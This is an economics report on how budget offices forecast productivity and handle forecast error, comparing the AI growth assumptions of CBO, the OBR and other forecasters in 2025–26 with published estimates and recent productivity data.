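Long forecasts need another approach, because history contains few independent examples of a long period. Müller and Watson (2016), in *Measuring Uncertainty about Long-Run Predictions*, used US data from 1947 to 2014, which contain only two separate 32-year periods. They discarded short-run movements and summarised each series by its average and 12 slow waves, the fastest of which takes about 11 years to complete. They then calculated ranges for average growth over the next 10 to 75 years, including growth in TFP and labour productivity. Because average growth itself may drift, their method widens the ranges so that they remain reliable under many kinds of drift.

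Allowing the trend to drift more than doubles the uncertainty in a 25-year forecast. If annual growth again varies by 1.5 points, the forecaster has 75 years of data, and the trend never changes, the two-thirds range for average growth over the next 25 years is about ±0.35 points, because good and bad years cancel out. If the trend instead drifts as the Kalman filter with a gain of 0.115 assumes, the range is about ±0.8 points. A central forecast of 1.6 percent then has a two-thirds range of 0.8 to 2.4 percent, and the range for 25 years is no narrower than the range for ten.

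Lunsford and West tested such ranges on historical data. They built them as if forecasting from each year from about 1918 on, aiming for ranges that would contain the outcome 68 percent of the time, and counted how often they did. They pooled productivity with GDP growth, inflation and other variables that tend to return to an average. For a simple model in which growth drifts back to its average, half of the success rates were between 61 and 80 percent at ten years and between 53 and 78 percent at 25 years. Müller and Watson's most flexible model did about as well. No model was reliable at 50 years, which is a reason for caution about Social Security's 75-year projections.

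However, fiscal rules usually apply to the central forecast, so a government can publish a wide fan chart and still set its budget as if that forecast were certain.

### Planning for bad news

Canada in the 1990s is the best-known case of deliberately cautious budget forecasting. The federal deficit was about C$40 billion in 1993–94, after years of missed targets. Paul Martin, the finance minister, began to base budgets on the average of private forecasts. He then adjusted that average to be more pessimistic and set aside a contingency reserve of C$2.5 billion to C$3 billion a year. If the reserve wasn't needed, it went toward reducing the debt. The budget was in surplus by 1997–98 and stayed there for eleven years.

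The reserve does not fully explain Canada's better budget results, since Martin also cut spending deeply, interest rates fell and the American boom raised Canadian exports. The reserve was also small, at around 0.3 percent of GDP. If the government had overestimated trend growth by half a point a year, the lost revenue would have exceeded the reserve by the fourth year. A reserve of this size protects a budget against an ordinary bad year, but does little against a lasting productivity error unless the government also lowers its growth assumption.

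Cautious forecasting caused a different problem once the deficit had gone. In March 2004 the government forecast a surplus of C$1.9 billion for the year then ending, but the actual figure was C$9.1 billion. Parliament had debated tax and spending plans without knowing how much money was available, and ministers often committed part of the surplus late in the year. After several such surprises, the government asked the economist Tim O'Neill to review its forecasting. He reported in 2005 that the promise never to run a deficit had encouraged officials to forecast too little revenue.

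A hidden margin also stops working once people expect it. If ministers know that the forecast is C$7 billion too low, they will plan to spend C$7 billion more than it allows. An openly stated reserve keeps the forecast a best guess and lets voters debate how large the reserve should be.

Britain's margin is visible as the gap between the forecast and the fiscal target. In November 2025 the OBR compared the chancellor's £22 billion margin with the average change in its forecasts from one Budget or Spring Statement to the next, which was £21 billion in the fourth year. If those changes follow a bell curve and are equally likely to be good or bad, the next one had roughly a one in five chance of wiping out the margin, compared with about one in three for the previous margin of £10 billion. Past chancellors had set aside £29 billion on average.

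### Treating windfalls as temporary

Revenue from some taxes swings so much that a forecaster can do better by ignoring its latest level. For example, a government can forecast capital gains tax at its normal share of GDP and save anything above that. Chile does this with copper revenue.

Forecasting capital gains tax at its normal share of GDP would have reduced the error in the American forecasts of 2001. In 1994, before the boom, the tax raised about 0.5 percent of GDP. At that share, CBO would have forecast about $55 billion for fiscal 2002 instead of $129 billion. The tax actually raised roughly $70 billion, so the forecast would have been about $15 billion too low instead of $60 billion too high. Over ten years, using the normal share would have removed only about half a trillion dollars from projected surpluses of $5.6 trillion, and it would not have corrected the errors on bonuses,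 stock options and wages.

California's 2014 savings rule works similarly. When capital gains taxes exceed 8 percent of the state's general tax revenue, the state must use the excess to build a reserve and pay down debts. The reserve had grown to more than $20 billion before the state began to draw on it in 2024 to cover a deficit. The rule didn't prevent that deficit, because the state had also raised its spending in the good years, but it meant the state had less to cut.

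It is hard to tell what level of revenue is normal. In March 2023 the OBR expected British corporation tax to fall back to historic levels, but profits and effective tax rates stayed high, and receipts were £10.9 billion above the forecast in 2023–24. In the same forecast it overestimated capital gains tax by £3.0 billion, because a burst of payments from the top 1 percent of payers didn't last. Treating every jump in revenue as temporary would have fixed the capital gains error but not the larger corporation tax error. However, a government that wrongly saves a permanent gain can spend it later, while one that wrongly spends a windfall must find the money again the next year.

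### Checking the record every year

British law requires the OBR to assess the accuracy of its forecasts at least once a year. In its October 2016 evaluation, the OBR argued that publishing its reasoning discourages forecasters from making judgements they couldn't justify in public. CBO also evaluates its forecasts regularly, and in October 2025 it asked outside advisers to discuss its method for TFP, according to the panel's agenda (CBO 2025).

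Evaluations of past forecasts have led to many changes in method. After underestimating net migration by 430,000 in one year, the OBR built its own model of migration by type of visa. It also changed how its inflation forecast responds to energy prices and revised its methods for forecasting VAT and welfare spending. Nobody has measured how much these changes reduced later errors, but each addressed a specific fault that the evaluations had found.

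The same evaluations did much less to correct productivity forecasts. The OBR published an evaluation every year but kept its productivity assumption too high until 2025. One reason is that the evaluations looked back over too short a period. The October 2024 report assessed a forecast only one year old, and its real GDP forecast was close, with growth of 0.1 percent against a forecast of 0.2 percent. Productivity had been weaker than expected, but employment had grown faster than expected, which hid the productivity error in the GDP figure. Since 2025 the OBR has also evaluated forecasts made two and about five years earlier, which makes trend errors easier to spot. Even a clear result can be hard to act on, because a forecaster can always attribute another weak year to the latest shock.

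### How well each method works

Each method addresses a different kind of error, and none of them predicts when the trend will change.

| Method | Error it addresses | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter or recency-weighted averaging window | Slow learning, bias | Moderate: clear gains after a break in simulations, but a larger average miss in the Australian example |
| Updating by a fixed fraction each year | Slow learning | Moderate: close to what US forecasters did anyway, but probably better than the OBR's record after 2010 |
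| Forecasting from the last two years | Slow learning, bias | Mixed: much better than the OBR at long horizons, but it would have failed in the United States in 1997 |
| Averaging several forecasters | Random error in any one forecast | Weak for trend productivity, because forecasters share the same mistakes |
| Fan charts and long-run ranges | False precision | Good at 10 years, fair at 25, none at 50 |
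| Openly stated reserve | Revenue swings, small biases | Moderate: Canada's results were good, but several other causes helped |
| Normal level for volatile taxes | Revenue swings | Moderate: it would have removed much of the capital gains error of 2002, but the normal level can change |
| Published yearly evaluation | Bias, faults in detailed models | Weak for trend productivity, better for individual taxes and inflation |

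## What budget offices assumed about AI in 2025 and 2026

In the winter of 2025–26, the US Congressional Budget Office (CBO) and the UK's Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) both expected generative AI to add little to growth. CBO assumed that AI would add about 0.1 percentage points a year to US growth between 2026 and 2036, and the OBR expected it to add 0.2 points a year to British productivity growth by 2030. The White House forecast total growth of about 3 percent a year, more than a percentage point above CBO's forecast.

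### CBO's tenth of a point

In January 2026, CBO (2026) forecast that the US economy would grow by 2.2 percent that year and by 1.8 percent a year in 2027 and 2028, when it expected the adoption of generative AI to support growth. In February, it extended the forecast to 2036. *The Congressional Budget Office's Updated Projections* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, puts the AI effect at 0.1 percentage points a year. Fortune (2026) reported that output would be 1 percent higher by 2036 than without AI. According to *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, CBO had never included such an adjustment in its baseline before.

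CBO adds the AI effect to its 25-year average of TFP growth, which already includes the gains from broadband, smartphones and online software. It therefore assumes that other inventions will keep arriving at their usual pace. If companies pay for AI by cutting other research and software projects, CBO is counting some of the extra 0.1 points twice.

CBO links the gain to how widely firms adopt AI. In a simplified calculation that is not CBO's own, the rise in output is roughly the share of the economy's work that firms do with AI, multiplied by the share of the cost that AI saves on that work. If firms used AI for 10 percent of all work by 2036 and cut the cost of that work by 10 percent, output would be about 1 percent higher. If they used it for half of all work and saved 20 percent, output would be about 10 percent higher, or about one percentage point of extra growth a year. Forecasters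 who agree about how AI works can therefore still make very different growth forecasts.

#### What offsets the gain

When CBO added AI to its forecast, real growth after 2026 stayed generally the same as in its January 2025 forecast (CBO, 2026), because it also expected fewer workers. It cut forecast population growth to 0.3 percent a year, half the rate it had expected a year earlier. Fortune reports that this leaves 2.4 million fewer people of working age in 2035. If three-quarters of them would have worked, the labour force will be about 1.8 million smaller, or roughly 1 percent. The smaller labour force therefore lowers output by about as much as AI raises it.

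CBO expects employers to add only 31,000 jobs a month in 2027 and 42,000 in 2028, an increase of 0.2 to 0.3 percent a year, so most growth has to come from productivity. If output grows by 1.8 percent, output per worker must grow by about 1.5 percent. When British productivity fell short of expectations in 2023, faster hiring hid the weakness in the GDP figures, but the United States can't count on faster hiring if CBO is right about the workforce.

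CBO doesn't expect growth to accelerate over the decade, even with AI. *The Economic Outlook for 2026 to 2036 in 17 Slides* (CBO, 2026) projects that potential output will grow by 2.1 percent a year to 2030 and by 1.8 percent a year from 2031 to 2036. The slowdown reflects slower growth in output per member of the labour force.

#### What happens if the gain doesn't arrive

CSIS warns that forecasters are now counting on AI to offset trade barriers and limits on immigration, and that those policies will cost far more if the gains don't appear. The warning is fair, but the sum at risk is modest. The Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget estimates that growth 0.1 percentage points slower would add about $220 billion to deficits over ten years, less than 1 percent of the $24.4 trillion that CBO projects. CBO estimates that the administration's actions on immigration cost about $0.5 trillion,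 more than twice as much.

The baseline includes riskier assumptions than the one about AI. CBO has to assume that annual appropriations will fall from 5.9 percent of GDP in 2026 to 4.8 percent in 2036, and AEI doubts that Congress will allow this. Keeping them at 5.9 percent would cost about $510 billion in 2036, while the extra growth from AI would bring in about $83 billion of revenue that year. The uncertainty about growth is also much larger than the AI adjustment. CBO sees a two-thirds chance that growth in current dollars will average between 2.7 and 5.1 percent a year through 2036, about 1.2 points either side of the middle.

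### The administration's forecast of 3 percent

The administration was more optimistic about 2026 than other forecasters. American Action Forum's *CBO Offers More Pessimistic View of Economy Than Other Forecasters* lists growth forecasts for that year of 3.2 percent from the White House budget office, 2.3 percent from the Federal Reserve and 2.2 percent from CBO. In an article on CBO's outlook, Lawder and Cowan reported that administration officials expected 3 to 4 percent for the year and had predicted that first-quarter growth could exceed 6 percent, as companies invested in factories and AI data centres.

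Growth has so far been closer to CBO's forecast than to the White House's. The economy grew 2.1 percent over the four quarters to mid-2026, according to the San Francisco Fed's *Productivity-Driven Growth Confronts Elevated Inflation*. In October, even optimistic Wall Street forecasters expected no more than 2.5 percent for the full year. By then, war in the Middle East had pushed up energy prices, which neither the White House nor CBO had foreseen.

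The longer-run disagreement matters far more for the budget. AEI compares CBO's forecast of 1.8 percent annual economic growth through 2036 with the administration's 3.0 percent. The 1.2-point gap is four times the average difference between their five-year forecasts since 1979. Over ten years, the higher rate would make the economy about 12 percent, or some $5.8 trillion, larger. If federal revenue stayed the same share of GDP, it would be about $1 trillion higher in 2036, a third of the $3.1 trillion deficit CBO projects for that year.

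If employment grows as slowly as CBO expects, 3 percent economic growth requires output per worker to grow by about 2.7 percent a year. Output per hour grew by 2.48 percent a year from 1995 to 2005, the best decade since 1973. The administration would need slightly faster productivity growth than that, with no slow years, or many more workers than CBO expects. The White House budget office assumes productivity growth of 2.41 percent for 2035, close to the rate of that decade.

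Investment in data centres supports the administration's forecast for 2026 better than its forecast for 2036. Statisticians count a new data centre in GDP as it is built, and subtract imported chips and equipment. If companies raise spending by $100 billion in one year and then hold it there, GDP growth rises only in the first year. Investment can keep raising growth only if it keeps increasing, or if the businesses that use the data centres become more productive.

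The administration also expects its July 2025 tax law to raise growth. CBO agrees, but AEI reports that CBO expects the extra growth to reduce deficits by only $280 billion over ten years, while higher interest rates add $405 billion to federal borrowing costs.

### Warsh's case for a boom without inflation

Kevin Warsh, who chairs the Federal Reserve, is the best-known advocate of the view that AI can make the economy grow quickly without raising inflation. In the Wall Street Journal in November 2025, before President Trump nominated him, he predicted that AI would push inflation down and argued that the central bank should stop treating fast growth and rising pay as causes of inflation.

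The argument depends on labour costs, as Greenspan's did in 1996. If AI raises productivity growth from 2 to 3 percent a year, pay can rise by 5 percent instead of 4 without adding to inflation, so the Federal Reserve has less reason to raise interest rates when the economy grows quickly.

The timing may be less favourable now, because companies are spending heavily on AI but most of the extra output should come later. Demand therefore rises before supply does. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper by Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), found that prices had climbed in industries that supply data centres, such as memory chips, while AI's effect on national productivity still appeared small.

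Greenspan could also point to low inflation. In July 2026 US consumer prices were rising by 3.7 percent a year, and investors expected the Federal Reserve to raise its main interest rate to about 4.25 percent by mid-2027. Energy prices explain part of that inflation, so it doesn't prove Warsh wrong, but he lacks the evidence that made Greenspan's case persuasive. The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco still estimated trend growth at 2 percent.

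Interest rates could rise even if Warsh is right about inflation. Faster productivity growth makes investment more profitable, so companies borrow more and compete with the government for savings. CBO gives faster productivity growth as one reason it expects interest rates to stay above their average of the past decade.

This disagreement has large consequences for the budget. Under CBO's 2024 rules of thumb, the saving from faster productivity growth would roughly double if AI also lowered interest rates by as much as it raised productivity growth, as Warsh's argument suggests. If interest rates rose by that amount instead, most of the saving would disappear.

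### How much growth would steady the debt

CBO plans to revise its view of AI. At the Minneapolis Fed conference in October 2026, the bank's president, Neel Kashkari, asked CBO's director, Swagel, whether AI could supercharge growth. Swagel replied that CBO had detected an increase in total factor productivity, and that its next forecasts, due early in 2027, would include its views on AI and show stronger growth. But he thought the deficit was too large for the extra growth to be enough, and Ma quotes him as saying it was "probably not plausible that growth alone will stabilize our fiscal trajectory".

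The table compares CBO's forecast of 1.8 percent with Swagel's rough estimate of the real growth needed to hold the debt ratio steady, and with three lower estimates. Figures are in percent a year, except in the last column, which is in percentage points.

| Estimate by | Growth needed to steady the debt | Extra growth compared with CBO's forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Treasury Secretary Bessent | 3 | 1.2 |
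| Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget | 3.3 | 1.5 |
| Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania | 3.5–4 | 1.7–2.2 |
| CBO's director | 5–6 | 3.2–4.2 |

Even the lowest estimate of the required boost is twelve times what CBO expects from AI. If CBO doubled or tripled its estimate of the AI effect in 2027, projected growth would still be well short of Bessent's 3 percent unless something else improved.

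Swagel also estimated that each percentage point added to the ratio of debt to GDP raises long-term interest rates by 0.015 points. CBO expects the ratio to rise from 101 to 120 percent by 2036, which would add about 0.3 points to rates. Once the Treasury had refinanced all its debt at the higher rate, the extra interest would cost about 0.3 percent of GDP a year, almost twice what the AI adjustment adds to revenue.

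### The OBR's central forecast and scenarios

In November 2025, the OBR expected AI's effect on productivity growth to build up gradually as more firms adopted it, reaching 0.2 percentage points a year by 2030. It forecast that TFP growth would rise from 0.3 percent in 2026 to 0.8 percent in 2030, with AI accounting for about two-fifths of the increase. It attributed the rest mainly to the fading of past shocks and partly to looser planning rules. The OBR thought AI would probably raise productivity less over those five years than information technology had before 2008.

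The British and American assumptions imply similar gains by 2030, although the British one looks twice as large. If the OBR's effect builds up evenly from 2026, it adds about 0.6 percent to output by 2030, compared with 0.5 percent in CBO's forecast. The OBR is more optimistic about what could follow. Bloomberg's *AI May Help Britain's Economy, But Not Soon Enough for Labour* (2025) reports the OBR's estimate that AI could add as much as 0.8 points to annual productivity growth within ten years, with most of the effect in the second half of that period. If the boost rose evenly from 0.2 points in 2030 to 0.8 in 2035, AI would have added about 3.4 percent to output by then, more than four-fifths of it after 2030.

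AI therefore does little to help chancellors meet a target for 2029–30. If the gains again build up evenly, AI would add about 0.4 percent to GDP by 2029. With taxes at about 38 percent of GDP, that would bring in roughly £5 billion, or about a quarter of the £22 billion margin Reeves had in November 2025.

The OBR also published two scenarios for productivity growth. The table shows the current budget in 2029–30 in billions of pounds, with deficits as negative numbers.

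| Scenario | Productivity growth in the medium term, percent a year | Current budget |
|---|---|---|
| Upside | 1.5 | +59 |
| Central forecast | 1.0 | +22 |
| Downside | 0.5 | −6 |

The upside scenario assumes both a larger boost from AI and that more of Britain's recent weakness is temporary, so the £37 billion difference between it and the central forecast is not an estimate of what AI alone is worth. To supply all of the improvement, AI would need to add 0.7 points a year by 2030, close to the most the OBR thought possible within ten years.

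In the downside scenario, productivity keeps growing at about the rate the OBR then measured for the years since the financial crisis. The ONS revision of September 2026 makes such slow growth in output per hour look less likely, but the risk to tax revenue is about as large as before.

### What changed in October 2026

In its October 2026 forecast, the OBR, by then chaired by Jonathan Haskel, an economist known for his research on intangible investment such as software and design, kept medium-term TFP growth at 0.8 percent and still expected AI to add 0.2 points a year. It slightly raised its forecast of labour productivity because businesses had invested more than expected, which increases capital per hour worked.

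The OBR repeated its November 2025 estimate that productivity growth half a percentage point faster would reduce borrowing by about £50 billion in 2030–31, and that growth half a point slower would increase it by about £40 billion. In the faster-growth scenario, the reduction is up from £37 billion the year before because the extra growth compounds.

The OBR also looked for AI's effect in different industries, reasoning that productivity should accelerate first in those that produce AI and later in those that adopt it. Growth in output per worker in information and communication rose from 5.6 percent a year in 2016 to 2019 to 7.6 percent between late 2024 and mid-2026. But it rose by about as much in hotels and restaurants, from 1.1 to 3.2 percent, where AI has probably had much less effect so far. In an official survey in September 2026, 30 percent of businesses said they used at least one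 kind of AI, up from 15 percent two years earlier. The OBR decided to keep watching the evidence.

AI could also cost the British government money before it raises much tax. Interest rates on government debt rose in all the G7 countries between February and October 2026, and some commentators attributed part of the rise to AI companies competing for finance. The OBR estimates that interest rates one point higher would add £16 billion to borrowing. A rise of a third of a point would therefore cancel the roughly £5 billion that AI brings in by 2029–30.

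### Forecasters with no separate figure for AI

Many official forecasts don't list AI separately but may still include some of its effect. Social Security's Trustees, for example, assume that productivity growth will return to a faster rate, which AI could help bring about. Adding an AI boost to their 1.63 percent assumption may therefore count some of the same growth twice.

Australia's Treasury is in a similar position. It assumes productivity growth half a percentage point higher than the Reserve Bank of Australia does, so AI could add part of that half point without making the Treasury's forecast too low. The European Commission, by contrast, cut its common total factor productivity growth rate in 2024.

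The International Monetary Fund (IMF) gives AI a role in short-term growth. The OBR, which bases its forecast for the world economy on the IMF's, reports that in July 2026 the IMF thought AI-driven growth in the technology sector had offset part of the damage from higher energy prices. The resulting forecast is for the world economy to grow by 3.0 percent in 2026, down from 3.4 percent in 2025, and by around 3 percent a year after that.

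The table brings these assumptions together. A dash means that the sources discussed here give no AI scenario.

| Body | Date | AI in the central forecast | AI scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBO | February 2026 | Adds 0.1 points a year from 2026 to 2036, or 1 percent of output by 2036 | – |
| White House | Early 2026 | No separate figure, but officials cite AI investment in support of growth of 3 percent or more | – |
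| OBR | November 2025 | Adds 0.2 points a year by 2030 | Productivity growth of 1.5 percent, partly from AI, gives a £59 billion surplus in 2029–30 |
| OBR | October 2026 | Adds 0.2 points a year in the medium term | Productivity growth half a point faster cuts borrowing by £50 billion in 2030–31 |
| Social Security Trustees | 2026 | No separate figure, but AI could help growth return to 1.63 percent | – |
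| Australian Treasury | March 2025 | No separate figure in an assumption of 1.2 percent | – |
| European Commission | 2024 | No separate figure in long-run TFP growth of 0.8 percent | – |
| IMF | July 2026 | AI offsets part of the energy shock in 2026 | – |

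## How far past errors are a guide to AI

CBO allows for a tenth of a percentage point of extra growth a year from AI. In 1997 it underestimated productivity growth by about 1.7 percentage points a year, largely because it did not foresee how much computers would add. If AI is like computers, today's forecasts could be wrong by a roughly similar amount. If AI spreads faster than computers did, or speeds up research, the error could be larger than any on record.

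### The case for comparing AI with computers

Economists call a technology general-purpose if it spreads widely, keeps improving and leads to many further inventions. Electricity and computers are the usual examples, and Carollo and colleagues at the Federal Reserve say AI appears to qualify. Syverson (2026), an economist at the University of Chicago, reckons that earlier technologies of this kind raised annual productivity growth by 1 to 1.5 percentage points for a decade or two.

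Aghion and Bunel (2024) write in *AI and Growth* that electricity raised productivity only about thirty years after its invention. Early electric factories kept the layout of water-powered mills, with all the machines placed along one central shaft that drove them. In the 1910s, small electric motors let each machine run on its own, so factories could arrange the machines in the order of the work. The economic historian Paul David called the electrified factory a "long-delayed and far from automatic business", in a passage that Rinehart (2026) quoted to the US Senate's banking committee.

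Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson described how such a delay distorts the statistics, an effect they called the productivity J-curve. Suppose a firm has 100 staff who each produce one unit a year, and it moves ten of them to redesigning its work around AI. Output falls to 90 while hours stay the same, so measured productivity falls by 10 percent. If the ten had built an office instead, statisticians would have counted the building as output, but they rarely count a better way of organising work. A year later the ten return to their old jobs, and the new methods let everyone produce 5 percent more. Output rises to 105, so measured productivity rises by 17 percent. Part of that rise is the return on the redesign, which the statistics never counted as investment.

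The three economists found that, for earlier technologies, measured productivity could be too low for well over a decade, by ten percent or more in total. Weak productivity figures would therefore not show whether AI had failed or was working, since either could produce them. To tell the difference, economists need evidence of whether firms are retraining staff and reorganising.

### Where AI may differ

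People have taken up AI faster than they took up earlier technologies. *Will AI Investments Pay Off?* (Wells, 2026) cites surveys in which 55 percent of Americans used AI by August 2025 and 78 percent of businesses had adopted it in 2024, ahead of personal computers and the internet at comparable stages. Users also need less new equipment for AI than they did for electricity, because most office workers already have a computer.

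But firms can have AI without using it heavily. *AI, Productivity, and Work* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a survey of executives by Federal Reserve researchers, found that adoption was widespread but shallow, and that measured gains were smaller than executives perceived. The US Census Bureau's survey, which measures use in the business itself, found that only 18 percent of firms were using AI in late 2025. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the research institute of the AI company Anthropic, assumes that in mid-2026 firms used AI for about a tenth of the work it could affect. Quick adoption gets the tools to firms sooner, but firms must still reorganise around them.

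The second possible difference matters more over ten years. Computers helped researchers calculate, whereas AI can do some of the research. Carollo and colleagues cite AlphaFold's predictions of protein structures, the resolution of the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics, and coding tools that speed up AI research. Productivity growth falls back once every firm has adopted a technology that only makes existing work cheaper, but it could stay higher if the technology makes new ideas arrive faster.

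The best reply is that research has bottlenecks. If a project's time is split evenly between analysis and laboratory work, AI that made the analysis instantaneous would only double the project's speed. Aghion and Bunel give the example of GNoME, an AI system that has suggested millions of new materials, which scientists must still test. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) traces the general argument to Charles Jones, who holds that the hardest steps to improve limit AI's effect on the production of ideas.

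Korinek, Jones and their colleagues model this argument. Even in their most extreme scenario, faster research raises labour productivity by well under 1 percent by 2030, because new ideas accumulate slowly and research still depends on physical tasks. They call this a likely lower bound, because the model leaves out some of the feedback between research and automation. The model also stops in 2030, while CBO's forecast runs to 2036. The comparison with computers is therefore more reliable for the next few years than for the end of a ten-year budget.

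### One formula, two answers

Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, and Aghion and Bunel used the same formula to estimate what AI will add to TFP over ten years:

TFP gain = share of work exposed to AI × share of that work where AI is worth using × cost saved on it × labour's share of cost

The MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* sets the two sets of inputs side by side.

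| | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of work exposed to AI | 20% | 60% | 3.0 |
| Share of exposed work where AI is worth using | 23% | 50% | 2.2 |
| Labour cost saved | 27% | 40% | 1.5 |
| Labour's share of cost | 53.5% | 57% | 1.07 |
| TFP gain over ten years | 0.66% | 6.8% | 10 |
| Gain per year, percentage points | 0.07 | 0.68 | 10 |

Acemoglu's calculation is 0.20 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.535 = 0.0066, and Aghion and Bunel's is 0.60 × 0.50 × 0.40 × 0.57 = 0.068. No single input explains the tenfold gap. Changing only the exposed share from 20 to 60 percent would raise Acemoglu's estimate to about 0.2 percentage points a year, still less than a third of Aghion and Bunel's.

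The exposed share differs because the underlying studies measured different things. Acemoglu's figure comes from a study of which tasks a language model could speed up substantially. Aghion and Bunel's comes from a study that compared AI with the abilities a job requires, which gives a much higher number. Their figure is also a share of tasks, which they assume is close to the share of GDP.

The second input, the share of tasks where AI would pay for itself, depends on the price of computing. Acemoglu's 23 percent comes from a study of computer vision that used current costs. Aghion and Bunel assume computing costs fall by 22 percent a year, which raises the share to about half within ten years. Holding costs fixed for a decade seems less plausible, though computer vision may be a poor proxy for generative AI under either assumption.

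To estimate cost savings, Acemoglu averaged the results of studies of customer service and professional writing. Aghion and Bunel added an experiment in which programmers worked 56 percent faster. Acemoglu had left it out because its task was too narrow to represent a programmer's job. This is a reasonable objection, because tasks that suit an experiment often suit AI.

Newer experiments find larger savings. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) tested AI on consulting, data analysis and management tasks, and found that people using it were 81 percent more productive. The paper assumes that better models will cut the time needed by 8 percent a year, which makes AI-assisted workers 175 percent more productive by the middle of the decade. It estimates a total gain of 0.199 × 1.751 × 0.57, or about 20 percent over ten years.

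That is almost certainly too high. The calculation assumes firms would use AI on every exposed task, including those where it isn't worth using. It also treats a 175 percent productivity gain as the cost saving, but nobody can save more than 100 percent of a cost. Work that goes 2.75 times as fast takes 64 percent less time, and with that figure the gain is about 7 percent. If firms used AI on only half of the exposed tasks, the gain would be about 3.6 percent. That is still more than five times Acemoglu's estimate, which uses almost the same exposed share.

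Korinek and colleagues use a similar formula to build scenarios for 2030. In the modest one, AI affects 20 percent of tasks, firms use it for 20 percent of that work, and the gain on each piece of work stays at today's level. In the extreme one, AI affects 50 percent of tasks, firms use it for 60 percent of that work, and the gain more than doubles in percentage terms. GDP growth in 2030 is 2.0 percent without AI, 2.4 percent in the modest scenario, 5.4 percent in a middle one and 15.4 percent in the extreme one. The formula multiplies these inputs, so moderately higher values for each produce much faster growth.

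### What economists expect if AI improves quickly

Published forecasts range more widely than these two. *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) lists a 2023 estimate by Goldman Sachs that AI would add 1.5 points to annual growth, and one by Martin Baily, Erik Brynjolfsson and Anton Korinek of 2.8 points. Penn Wharton put the total gain in GDP by 2035 at 1.5 percent, or about 0.15 points a year.

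Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, surveyed 69 economists between October 2025 and February 2026, along with AI specialists and people with a proven record of accurate forecasting, to find out why forecasters disagree. Respondents first estimated the chances of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030, ranging from AI that is a capable assistant in the slow case to AI that surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks in the rapid case. On average, the economists gave slow progress a 39 percent chance, moderate progress 47 percent and rapid progress 14 percent.

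They then forecast US growth, both overall and assuming rapid progress. The table gives their median forecasts in percent a year.

| | 2025–29, overall | 2025–29, rapid progress | 2045–49, overall | 2045–49, rapid progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5 | 3.3 | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| AI specialists | 2.5 | 3.7 | 3.0 | 5.3 |
| Proven forecasters | 2.5 | 3.7 | 2.5 | 4.0 |

The economists' overall forecast is about half a point above the typical official one. If AI progresses rapidly and outperforms people at most tasks, they expect it to add only 0.8 points to growth over the rest of the decade. In their written explanations, they most often mentioned slow adoption, citing electricity and personal computers as examples. They also mentioned an ageing population, trade conflicts, and shortages of power and chips.

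Karger and colleagues found that most of the disagreement among long-run forecasts remained when everyone assumed the same AI capabilities, contrary to Cunningham's earlier argument that forecasters disagree mainly about how capable AI will become. Better information about AI models would therefore settle less of the disagreement than one might expect. The gap between Acemoglu's forecast and that of Aghion and Bunel fits this finding, since much of it comes from how they measure exposure to AI and whether they expect firms to find it worth paying for.

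The survey has limits as evidence. Most of the invited economists did not take part, and those who did were younger and more often European, though adjusting for this changed the results little. The answers also predate most of 2026, and AI models have kept improving quickly. More importantly, economists who reason from electricity and computers can't provide an independent check on whether those are good precedents for AI.

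### Reading the productivity figures of 2026

US productivity growth has already picked up. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), published in December, puts growth in output per hour in the nonfarm business sector at 2.3 percent a year since the end of 2019, compared with 1.5 percent from 2007 to 2019. Output per hour is about 5 percent higher than it would have been at the old rate.

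Chance could explain some of this. The pickup is 0.8 points, and if annual growth varies by about 1.5 points, as it has in the past, an average over 6.75 years has a typical random error of about 0.6 points (1.5 ÷ √6.75). The figures also change after publication. In November the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* gave growth over the year to the third quarter, and that figure was revised up to 2.4 percent within a month. Quartz (2026) reported a downward revision in June, when annualised growth for the first quarter fell from 0.8 to 0.3 percent.

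#### How much of the pickup is AI

Most researchers attribute little of the pickup in productivity growth to AI. Carollo and colleagues trace it mostly to causes that predate generative AI. Syverson likewise notes that growth sped up when AI investment was still tiny compared with the economy. In a Kansas City Fed analysis, *A New U.S. Productivity Chapter?*, Cakir Melek and Miller (2026) found that a few industries account for most of the gains. Industries that use more AI have grown faster, but this explains little of the national change.

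CSIS offers another explanation for the pickup in productivity growth. Companies kept more workers than they needed in 2020 and 2021 because they expected demand to recover, and have since brought hours back in line with output. Labour input has grown about 1.3 percentage points a year more slowly than it did from 2013 to 2019, while output has grown at about the same pace. On this account, the slowdown in hours is large enough to explain the whole pickup without any contribution from better technology. A measure of TFP that removes the effect of working staff and machines harder rose by only 0.07 percent in the year to early 2026.

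CSIS also found that industries that had kept the most surplus workers later slowed their growth in hours worked the most. None of six measures of exposure to AI predicted which industries did this. If CSIS is right, the productivity gain will not continue, because firms can release surplus workers only once. CSIS estimates that a full reversal of the labour-driven part of the pickup would add $2.2 trillion to federal borrowing over ten years.

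The evidence for this is good up to 2024, when the detailed industry data end, and weaker for 2025 and 2026, when AI use grew most. CSIS also writes that hours are falling, but Bureau of Labor Statistics data show them rising by 0.4 percent a year since 2019 and by 0.2 percent in the latest year. In the third quarter of 2026, output grew at an annual rate of 4.9 percent with no change in hours, which doesn't look like productivity growth from cutting staff, though one quarter proves little.

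The economist Alex Imas takes a more hopeful view of the newer data, concluding in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* in March 2026 that large upward revisions were showing signs of gains from AI. But in that month's revision, the Bureau of Labor Statistics cut its estimates of hours for 2024 and 2025 and left output unchanged, which fits CSIS's account equally well.

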